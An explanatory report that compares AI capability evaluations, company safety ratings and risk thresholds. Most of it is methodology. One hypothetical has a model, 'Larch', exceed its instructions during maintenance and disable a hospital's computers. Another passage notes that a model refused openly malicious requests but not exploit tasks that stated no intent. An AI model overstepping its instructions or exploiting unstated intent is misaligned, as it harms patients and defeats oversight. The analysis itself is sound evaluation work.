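CAISI inferred the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The method works even if the models were not all tested on the same benchmarks, because a model that solves hard tasks can rank above one that solves easy ones. It can also estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a subset of the tasks, as it did for V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges.

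CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. Opus 4.6 has 999 points and V4 Pro has 800, so the odds for Opus 4.6 are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, times those for V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so Opus 4.6 should have odds of about 3.1 to 1 and solve the task about 76% of the time.

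The 26-point gap applies to a single task of medium difficulty, and the gap on a whole benchmark will usually be smaller. If V4 Pro solves the three tasks in a benchmark 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, it averages 50%. Opus 4.6, with 3.1 times the odds on each task, would solve them 14%, 76% and 98% of the time and average 63%. The gap is only 13 points because neither model has much chance on the hardest task and both nearly always solve the easiest. For the same reason, a benchmark on which every good model scores above 90% is little help in telling which model is ahead.

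The one-parameter model assumes that ability is a single quantity. If Opus 4.6 has a higher θ than V4 Pro, the formula gives it a better chance on every task, including the mathematics problems on which V4 Pro did better. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. But the resulting score can still be a poor guide to a particular danger, because skill at competition mathematics and skill at hacking both raise it.

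### From a score to a number of months

CAISI calculates the lag by plotting the scores against the models' release dates and fitting a straight trend line to each country's frontier models. The lag is the time between the two lines at the same level of capability. The closest American match for V4 Pro is GPT-5, from about eight months earlier.

Converting a gap in points to a gap in months depends on how fast the frontier moves. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without this feature, the rate was six points a year. A model that trails by seven points is six months behind at the faster rate and 14 months behind at the slower one.

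Progress is also uneven. GPT-5 scored roughly 800 on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 six months later, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 two months after that. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, so it trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 had been only a little better than Opus 4.6, the lag based on V4 Pro's match with GPT-5 would still have been eight months, but V4 Pro would have been much closer to the best American model.

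The two units suit different purposes. AISI uses months because it wants to know how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best hacking capabilities. The score is better for showing how much stronger the best models are now. AISI warns that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Measuring the lag by release dates also assumes that developers release models about equally soon after building them. If American companies held each model back for three months longer than Chinese companies did, the lag in release dates would understate the lag in capability by three months.

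Chance variation in the test results is a smaller concern. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. The frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the margin equals about half a month of progress at that rate. But it covers only chance variation on the tasks used, and would be just as narrow if those were the wrong tasks.

### Objections to CAISI's choice of benchmarks

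A defender of DeepSeek could say that CAISI chose tests on which V4 Pro does badly. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, so outsiders can't check it. CAISI is also an American government body that compares American models with Chinese ones. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results.

The reply answers the charge that CAISI picked its tests after seeing how V4 Pro did on them, which DeepSeek was able to do when it wrote its own report. But a test suite can unintentionally favor one side from the start, for instance if its designers think mostly of what American models do well. Keeping PortBench secret makes it harder to check, but it also means that no developer can have trained a model on the answers. A third party with access could check the test while keeping it secret.

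Even when the suite is fixed in advance, someone still has to choose the weights. CAISI counts each of its five domains equally. Mathematics has three benchmarks, while cyber and abstract reasoning have one each, so the one abstract reasoning benchmark counts as much as all of mathematics. In a rough comparison using simple averages of the published percentages, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points when each domain has equal weight and by 4.8 when each benchmark does.

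Weighting mattered little for ESG ratings, but it can matter more here because there are only five domains, and V4 Pro is ahead in some and well behind in others. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody has said what the score is for. For a judgment about attacks on hospitals, mathematics should count for much less than a fifth and cyber for much more. For V4 Pro, that would put more of the weight on a single benchmark whose score CAISI partly estimated.

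### GLM-5.2 as a check

If scope explains most of the gap between eight months and five, the two institutes should agree when both look only at cyber. Their reports on GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, allow a test of this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) fits one IRT scale to all its benchmarks and a separate one to its cyber benchmarks alone. GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the cyber scale. AISI also matched it to Opus 4.6 on its own narrow tasks. Both comparisons give a lag of about four months, although the tasks were different.

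On CAISI's overall scale, the closest match was the older GPT-5.2, which makes the lag six months. The same assessor, testing the same model at the same time, got lags two months apart by changing the scope. It is therefore plausible that scope also explains much of the three-month gap over V4 Pro.

The agreement on cyber is encouraging but only approximate. Matching a model to the nearest earlier one is imprecise because the frontier models came out months apart, and any result between two of them gets rounded to one. The choice of task also still matters, as it did with V4 Pro. On AISI's cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. An assessor using only ranges would have disagreed with CAISI about cyber too.

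The comparison for V4 Pro lacks a CAISI estimate of its lag on cyber alone. CAISI has little evidence for one, since its report on GLM-5.2 gives no result for V4 Pro on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test later used in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Running that test on V4 Pro would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the overall figure.

GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, rated the model higher, placing its coding capability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real software problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. Because CAISI measured both scores, differences between its set-up and Z.ai's can't easily explain the 12-point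 gap. Z.ai's claim therefore seems to depend on which coding tests one counts. It doesn't conflict with the findings on cyber, for which Z.ai reported no results.

### Two ratings of companies' safety practices

The method also works on ratings of AI companies, which resemble ESG ratings more closely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain they review, and the institute averages the grades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, using only their published safety frameworks. Five companies appear in both assessments.

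| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | 21% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |

The two assessments use different units, so 34% can't be read as a worse verdict than C+. SaferAI took its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a high score reflects decades of practice. The rankings can be compared, however, and they differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta.

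Stelling and colleagues noticed the same reversal against an earlier edition of the index and attributed it to scope. They looked only at what companies promise in their frameworks, while the other ratings also count safety research and detailed reports on models. This explanation can now be checked, because one of the index's six domains covers frameworks alone and uses SaferAI's own indicators. In that domain Google DeepMind gets a C, worth 2.0 on the institute's scale, and Meta a C−, worth 1.7. The gap between them falls from about 0.7 to about 0.3. Scope seems to account for more than half of the gap, but it doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Google DeepMind is still ahead.

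Weighting could explain the rest of the disagreement. SaferAI gives equal weight to risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Google DeepMind leads Meta on treatment, by 27% to 20%, but trails on the other three. If treatment counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would score 21.8% and Meta 21.0%, reversing their order. The Future of Life Institute lets its experts weight the indicators within a domain as they see fit, and they may well have given more weight to treatment.

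The difference could equally come from measurement. SaferAI's researchers worked through a checklist, gave no credit for practices that a framework doesn't mention, and marked down phrases such as "may consider". Google DeepMind lost points for such wording. An expert who grades the whole domain at once might be more lenient about wording. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts differed from SaferAI in how they scored the practices or in how they weighted them.

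Before choosing between these explanations, one should check that both groups rated the same documents. Berg and colleagues took all their ratings from one year, but here the dates differ. For example, SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, while the index uses evidence up to June 2026. In the index, Google DeepMind gets credit for a framework update that added manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But the version SaferAI scored already covered manipulation, so it is unclear how much the difference in dates matters for this company.

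The reversal may also be too small to need explaining. SaferAI's scores for the two companies are one percentage point apart, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50% on a criterion. It would be fairer to say that the two companies are tied on their frameworks and that Google DeepMind does better on the index's wider set of practices.

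A rater effect is harder to rule out. Anthropic leads in five of the index's six domains, which could mean that it is better at nearly everything or that a good general impression raised its grades. The Future of Life Institute could make this testable by asking its experts to grade each indicator separately and publishing each expert's grades anonymously. SaferAI has a more specific problem. It discloses that it helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which it then ranked third of twelve. The index doesn't cover G42, so there is no second rating to compare with SaferAI's.

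## Matching threat categories and risk thresholds

AI assessors have no common set of threat categories, and the categories determine whether a disagreement is about scope or measurement. Suppose Larch puts a hospital's computers out of action. A gang may have told it to, or it may have gone beyond its instructions during routine maintenance. A classification by harm groups the two events together because the patients suffer the same harm, while a classification by cause separates them. Two assessors could therefore count the same incidents and report different totals.

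### What the classifications sort by

The broadest classification is MIT's AI Risk Repository, which brings together more than 1,700 risks from the literature, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The repository sorts risks by cause and by domain. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after the model was deployed. Its domain taxonomy has seven areas, including privacy, misinformation, malicious use and failures of AI systems themselves. The gang's attack belongs under malicious use, and the botched maintenance belongs under system failures.

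The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much narrower. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those who do must always assess four named systemic risks. Developers' own frameworks mostly sort risks by capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is older, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

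| Classification | Sorts mainly by | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Cause, and area of harm | Seven areas, from discrimination to AI system failures |
| EU Code of Practice | Type of threat | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability and use | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
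| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Capability | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Misuse, AI research or misalignment | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of its policy listed the danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. The gap became visible in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it "High" and applied the safeguards it had promised for that level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten. No threshold in Anthropic's policy applied, but the company still held the model back from general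 release. A company with an empty cell in a table like this one has made no advance commitment, but it may still act on the risk.

Automated AI research is especially hard to categorize because it could make every other danger arrive sooner but isn't a harm in itself. The MIT repository puts AI development in a subdomain for dangerous capabilities, next to persuasion and cyber-offense. The EU Code lists it as a capability that can give rise to systemic risk, but not as one of its four risks. Each of the three developers gives it its own category.

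### A crosswalk for automated AI research

A *crosswalk* is a table that maps the categories of one classification onto those of another. In the crosswalk below, a match is *exact* if the same observation would satisfy each developer's wording, *partial* if some observations would satisfy one wording but not another, and *missing* if a developer has nothing comparable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Match |
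|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of research | AI and others, such as energy and weapons; only AI evaluated for now | AI | AI | Exact for OpenAI and Google DeepMind; partial for Anthropic |
| Speed | "double the rate of progress" | A new model generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Partial |
| Baseline | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI | Progress in 2024 | Historical rates | Partial |
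| Duration | Doubling defined over a year | "several months" | None given | Partial; missing for Google DeepMind |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the speed-up | Use of the model results in the speed-up | Partial |
| Full automation | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A superhuman research scientist agent | Models could replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Partial |
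| Earlier warning level | None | As useful as giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer | None | Missing for two |

Either full automation of research or the speed-up is enough to meet Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, while Google DeepMind treats them as two separate levels. The distinction matters because AI can speed up research a great deal before it can replace the researchers. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

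Anthropic's speed threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which takes more than staff working twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to produce such a doubling, since they also need computing power for experiments. A survey in which researchers reported working twice as fast would therefore not show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

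Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR then spent months investigating with access to internal data and published its results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

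Applied to the other developers' thresholds, the same estimate leads to different verdicts:

- **Anthropic:** uncertain, because the threshold of two lies in the middle of the range.
- **OpenAI:** not crossed on speed, because even the top of the range is well below five.
- **Google DeepMind:** probably crossed, if a doubling counts as "substantially" faster.

Informed readers disagree even when they apply only Anthropic's threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its "early warning threshold", but agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR and Anthropic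 can thus agree about the danger while disagreeing about the threshold, so anyone reconciling their assessments should record the two judgments separately.

A crosswalk also needs version numbers, because thresholds change. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help. If the expected rate were 16 points a year on some index and the fastest extended rate were 20, the threshold would have risen from 32 points a year to 40. A company could therefore drop below its own threshold without any change to its models. Anterola and colleagues published their comparison twelve days after version 3.4 took effect, and it still uses the April wording.

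### What a crosswalk loses

OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks both use the label "High", but their thresholds differ. METR quotes both thresholds for biological threats. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating *known* biological or chemical threats. Microsoft rates a model High if it meets a similar criterion, involving a person with a science education and a known threat, or if it gives meaningful help to someone with a PhD in developing and delivering a *novel* threat.

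Suppose the model Larch helps experts design new pathogens but is no use to beginners, who can't carry out its instructions. Microsoft would rate it High. Larch wouldn't meet OpenAI's High threshold, so OpenAI would rate it below High or, if the pathogens were dangerous enough, at its top level, "Critical". A crosswalk that matched the two Highs by name would be wrong in both cases. Marking them as a partial match would be correct but wouldn't explain how they differ, so each partial match needs an example of a model that meets one threshold but not the other.

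Thresholds with different names can also cover similar threats. Anterola and colleagues match OpenAI's High with Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift level 1", because all three concern people without rare expertise. But Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and does not describe their education. The distinction matters because a model might help a wealthy cult with no biologists but not a biologist with no money, or the reverse.

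Developers also use different baselines to measure how much help a model gives. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If the 2023 models already gave most of the help that Larch gives, Larch would look much more dangerous against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's.

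### Stating the assumed attacker

Uplift depends on the attackers as well as the model. Suppose Larch raises an untrained gang's chance of breaking into a hospital's network from 2% to 12%, and a state-backed team's chance from 60% to 66%. An assessor who studies the gang will report that Larch makes success six times as likely, while one who studies the state-backed team will report that it makes success a tenth more likely. Both are correct, but the average of their figures would be wrong for both groups.

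Zhang argues that common test methods build in such assumptions without stating them. In a controlled trial, for example, biology students may stand in for terrorists with some training, whereas expert testers stand in for a more capable attacker. Zhang's proposal would have assessors describe the attacker by six attributes *before* they run a test. For the two groups in the Larch example, the profiles might look like this:

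| Attribute | The gang | The state-backed team |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Runs ready-made hacking tools | Writes its own |
| Prior domain knowledge | None about hospitals | Has worked on hospital systems |
| Organizational capacity | Four friends | Sixty staff with set roles |
| Operational infrastructure | A few rented servers | Its own servers in several countries |
| Financial capacity | $5,000 | $10 million |
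| Time horizon | Two weeks | Two years |

The assessor then designs the test to fit the profile. An assessor concerned with the gang should give testers two weeks and ready-made tools, while one concerned with the team should use experts with a much larger budget. Zhang compares the profile to the analysis plans that medical researchers register before a trial. The profile would prevent an assessor from testing first and then choosing the attacker for whom the result looks best. Zhang considers the profile most urgent for open-weight models, since a developer can't withdraw one after discovering that it profiled the wrong attacker.

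The six attributes describe an attacker's means but not its aims, so a profile would leave out the gang's need to collect a ransom safely, which is central to the dispute between the company and the institute. The attributes also omit the number of such attackers, which is needed to estimate total harm.

### Expected harm as a common quantity

Anterola and colleagues try to go further than a crosswalk and derive minimum thresholds, or *floors*, that all developers could share. A company could still set stricter ones. For misuse, they translate each threshold into *expected harm*, the average amount of harm that would follow in a year. The harm from one type of attack is

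E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (uncertainty range $100 billion to $1 trillion), which they divide among ten types of attack. Phishing for passwords, for instance, accounts for $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success. If AI raised attempts to 88 million and the success rate to 11%, the phishing total would rise by $16.8 billion to $96.8 billion, and AI would be responsible for the increase.

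Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower when only screened users have access, and can be above 1 for open weights. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year with public access. To bring this below $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

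These figures are mostly illustrative, because the authors chose the success rates, the split among attack types and the exposure factors themselves. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, although removing all the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing would still leave about $18 billion. The comparison with California's law is a bigger problem. The law's $1 billion figure refers to damage from a single incident, but most of the $67.9 billion comes from millions of small crimes, none of which would come near the legal definition.

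The proposed floor, or lowest threshold, for cyber risk doesn't depend on any of the dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing the 32-step network attack in at least some attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and a fixed test set-up. No model before 2026 had done so. The floor includes a token limit because models succeed more often with more tokens.

Anterola and colleagues don't want the result to depend on one lucky success, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they name, a single success always meets this condition. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so the open-weight model Kimi K3, which had one, would be over the floor if the set-up qualified. Requiring a lower end above 1% would exclude one success in ten but still include GPT-5.5's two.

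Crossing this floor is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, but they would come too late for Kimi K3 because users can already download the model and remove any safeguards. A floor for open-weight models is useful only if the developer runs the test before release.

### Why biology has no floor yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties and divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones, so the effect of AI depends on which stages it helps with. If AI guaranteed success at a stage that attackers already pass 90% of the time, the overall chance can rise by only a ninth, but at a stage they pass 1% of the time, it could rise 100-fold.

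Current tests mostly cover the stages where knowledge is the obstacle, and hardly any cover practical stages such as preparing and delivering an agent. Multiplying together one probability of success per stage can also underestimate the risk if an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. For example, if buying a pathogen and collecting it from nature each have an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of obtaining it.

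The formula requires data that don't exist. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can count attempts, measure success rates or check predictions against outcomes. The closest thing to a full test is Anthropic's trial with human participants, in which people did 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set the warning level at 2 times. But the samples were small, Anthropic published no margins of error, and the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, so the results can't show whether models are approaching that level.

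Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a floor would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the floor if its help was concentrated at the practical stages and raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, for example two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated cases. No one has yet published these estimates.

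### The rate of progress as a common quantity

Expected harm doesn't work for automated AI research either, because nobody can list the ways in which faster progress might cause damage. Anterola and colleagues use the speed of progress itself, in three steps:

1. Measure capability with a composite index such as Epoch AI's.
2. Fix a baseline rate from an earlier period, so that gradual acceleration doesn't keep raising the standard.
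3. Divide the company's recent rate by the baseline.

A company crosses the floor if its models improve at least five times as fast as the baseline over three months or more.

Anterola and colleagues get this figure by comparing the thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that progresses at five times the normal speed for three months makes 15 months of progress, which is 12 months more than normal. At twice the normal speed for a year, it makes two years of progress, which is also 12 months more than normal. They conclude that the thresholds are equivalent in this sense, and choose OpenAI's as the floor because it requires more advanced capabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold is worded vaguely enough to fit as well.

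Thresholds that allow the same amount of extra progress can still be triggered by different events. A company whose progress doubles for a year could cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching the floor of five times the baseline. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is close to this case.

The worked example shows the same problem. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of about 16, which comes from two models released in 2024 and early 2025. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos does not cross their floor. The ratio exceeds Anthropic's factor of two, but Anthropic would also require evidence that AI was a substantial cause and that progress was faster than in any earlier period.

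The index can't separate the effects of AI from those of extra computing power without internal data on both. Release dates are also a poor substitute for the dates when a company's own staff start using its models. A company could even stay below the floor by delaying a release, which would spread the same gain over more time.

### Should thresholds be common at all?

Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds because a company with weak thresholds pressures others to weaken theirs. Developers have some sympathy for shared rules. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their standards of evidence, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes a starting point for common safety standards.

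One objection is that it's too early to standardize thresholds. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because understanding of AI risk is still developing. Tests also become outdated quickly. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because the best models already solve about 93% of it, so a law that had made it the standard would already be out of date. Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that even their own lowest cyber floor is no longer the main policy question, and they propose higher floors for finding new software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

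A common threshold could also remove useful variety. If every assessor uses the same 32-step attack, they will all miss a model that is poor at that attack but good at another kind. Companies might also treat the common threshold as all that is expected of them. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability has no counterpart at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach it. If the three companies had earlier kept only the thresholds they all shared, OpenAI might not have had a Critical level by then.

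These are good reasons not to impose one threshold yet, but they don't justify leaving the differences unexplained. Regulators could require each developer to fill in the same crosswalk, giving its threshold, assumed attacker and baseline, and an observation that would count as crossing the threshold. A developer without a threshold would have to write "none" and give a reason. The EU Code already requires some of this. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, but they can choose the tiers themselves.

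Such a rule would have made Anthropic explain, before Mythos, why it had no cyber threshold, and it would let outsiders apply one company's threshold to another's model. It would add little work, since a developer with a real threshold can already say what would cross it. But a company could comply by stating a very weak threshold, and its competitors would still be under pressure to match it.

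## Checking whether the measurements are comparable

Two assessors can use the same threat model and threshold and still report different scores for Larch because they tested it differently. Some differences in set-up change a score by one point and others by almost 30. Anyone reconciling the scores needs to know which settings matter most and how to tell whether any remaining gap is larger than chance would explain.

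### Scaffolds and question formats

A scaffold can change how safe a model appears to be. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate copies each answer one part, and a final step combines the answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analyzed 60,112 answers.

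ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, well within the 2-point margin Gringras had set beforehand for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in 14. This is probably because most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. The separate copies then worked on a different question from the one Gringras scored.

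The average hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better, so an assessor can't correct for a scaffold by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

Question format affected measured safety even without a scaffold. When Gringras gave the models identical questions without answer options, measured safety rose by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 best on sycophancy in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the difference in grading may explain part of the gap. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for key phrases instead of using a language model, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

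Scaffolds made a bigger difference in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and working in several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 of these tasks, three times each, with ReAct and two scaffolds that make the model plan first. The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. GPT-5.5's gap on the same tasks was 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus 4.7 gained more from planning on the harder tasks than Anthropic's weaker models did.

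The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, since ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

The two studies are compatible. A model can answer a question about social bias in one reply, but it needs many actions to finish a GAIA task, so the scaffold matters more. Most hacking tests also require many actions, so someone reconciling their results should expect the scaffold to matter.

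### Budgets and attempts

"One million tokens" can describe very different amounts of work. CAISI sets that limit for its hacking challenges but counts *weighted* tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each token it reads counts 2%, plus another 23% if the token is new. Repeated tokens add up because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose Larch writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new. The weighted total is 300,000 + 400,000 + 230,000 = 930,000, which is within the limit. An assessor who counted every token equally would report more than 20 times as many tokens for the same run.

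Time limits favor fast models. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit-writing tasks, for two-hour and six-hour limits. In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. But Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 writes 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 only 40. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can write about 830,000 tokens in two hours, which would take Kimi K3 almost six. Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks with the six-hour limit, so GLM-5.3's lead shrinks from 69 tasks to 35 when both models can write roughly the same number of tokens.

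*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which introduced the benchmark used on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, limits each run to 300 turns instead. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. The paper rejects time limits because a provider may be slow on the day of the test, and cost limits because prices per token vary about tenfold between models. Turn limits aren't neutral either, since some models write three times as much per turn as others. The right limit depends on the threat model. A gang with $5,000, for example, is limited by cost, and could afford 24 runs at Mythos Preview's average of $204 a run.

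Testers combine repeated attempts in different ways, so the number of attempts matters. An ExploitBench task has up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Lee and Brumley run each task three times and credit every milestone the model reaches in at least one run. Suppose Larch reaches milestones A and B in the first run, only A in the second, and A and C in the third. It gets credit for all three, although it averaged 1.7 per run. The combined score measures what a model can do at all, which matters if an attacker can retry freely. The average is more relevant if the first failure sets off an alarm.

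### Prompts, safeguards and contamination

Small changes in wording can help one model and hurt another. Lee and Brumley repeated their tests with "nudges", automatic instructions to submit work or keep going. With nudges, GPT-5.5 built the basic components of an exploit for 22 of the 41 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 8, down from 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. On mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

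Conclusions about safeguards depend on what the tester asks for. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious intent. Assessors who each ran only one of these sets could honestly reach conflicting conclusions about whether GLM-5.2 refuses to help attackers.

*Contamination* occurs when a model has already seen the test or its answers. Lee and Brumley published their test environments and many transcripts, which lets others check the work but also lets developers train later models on the published material. The answers to the GAIA tasks that Starace used are also public, and Starace didn't carry out a planned check on tasks with hidden answers. A model can also look up answers during a test, so Z.ai let GLM-5.3 reach only a short list of websites.

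A model that does well on public tests and badly on a private one may have been trained on the public questions. GLM-5.2's weak result on CAISI's unpublished PortBench fits this pattern, but PortBench may require different skills from the public coding tests. Testing the model on public-style questions written after its release would help distinguish the two explanations.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

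In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes on software tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

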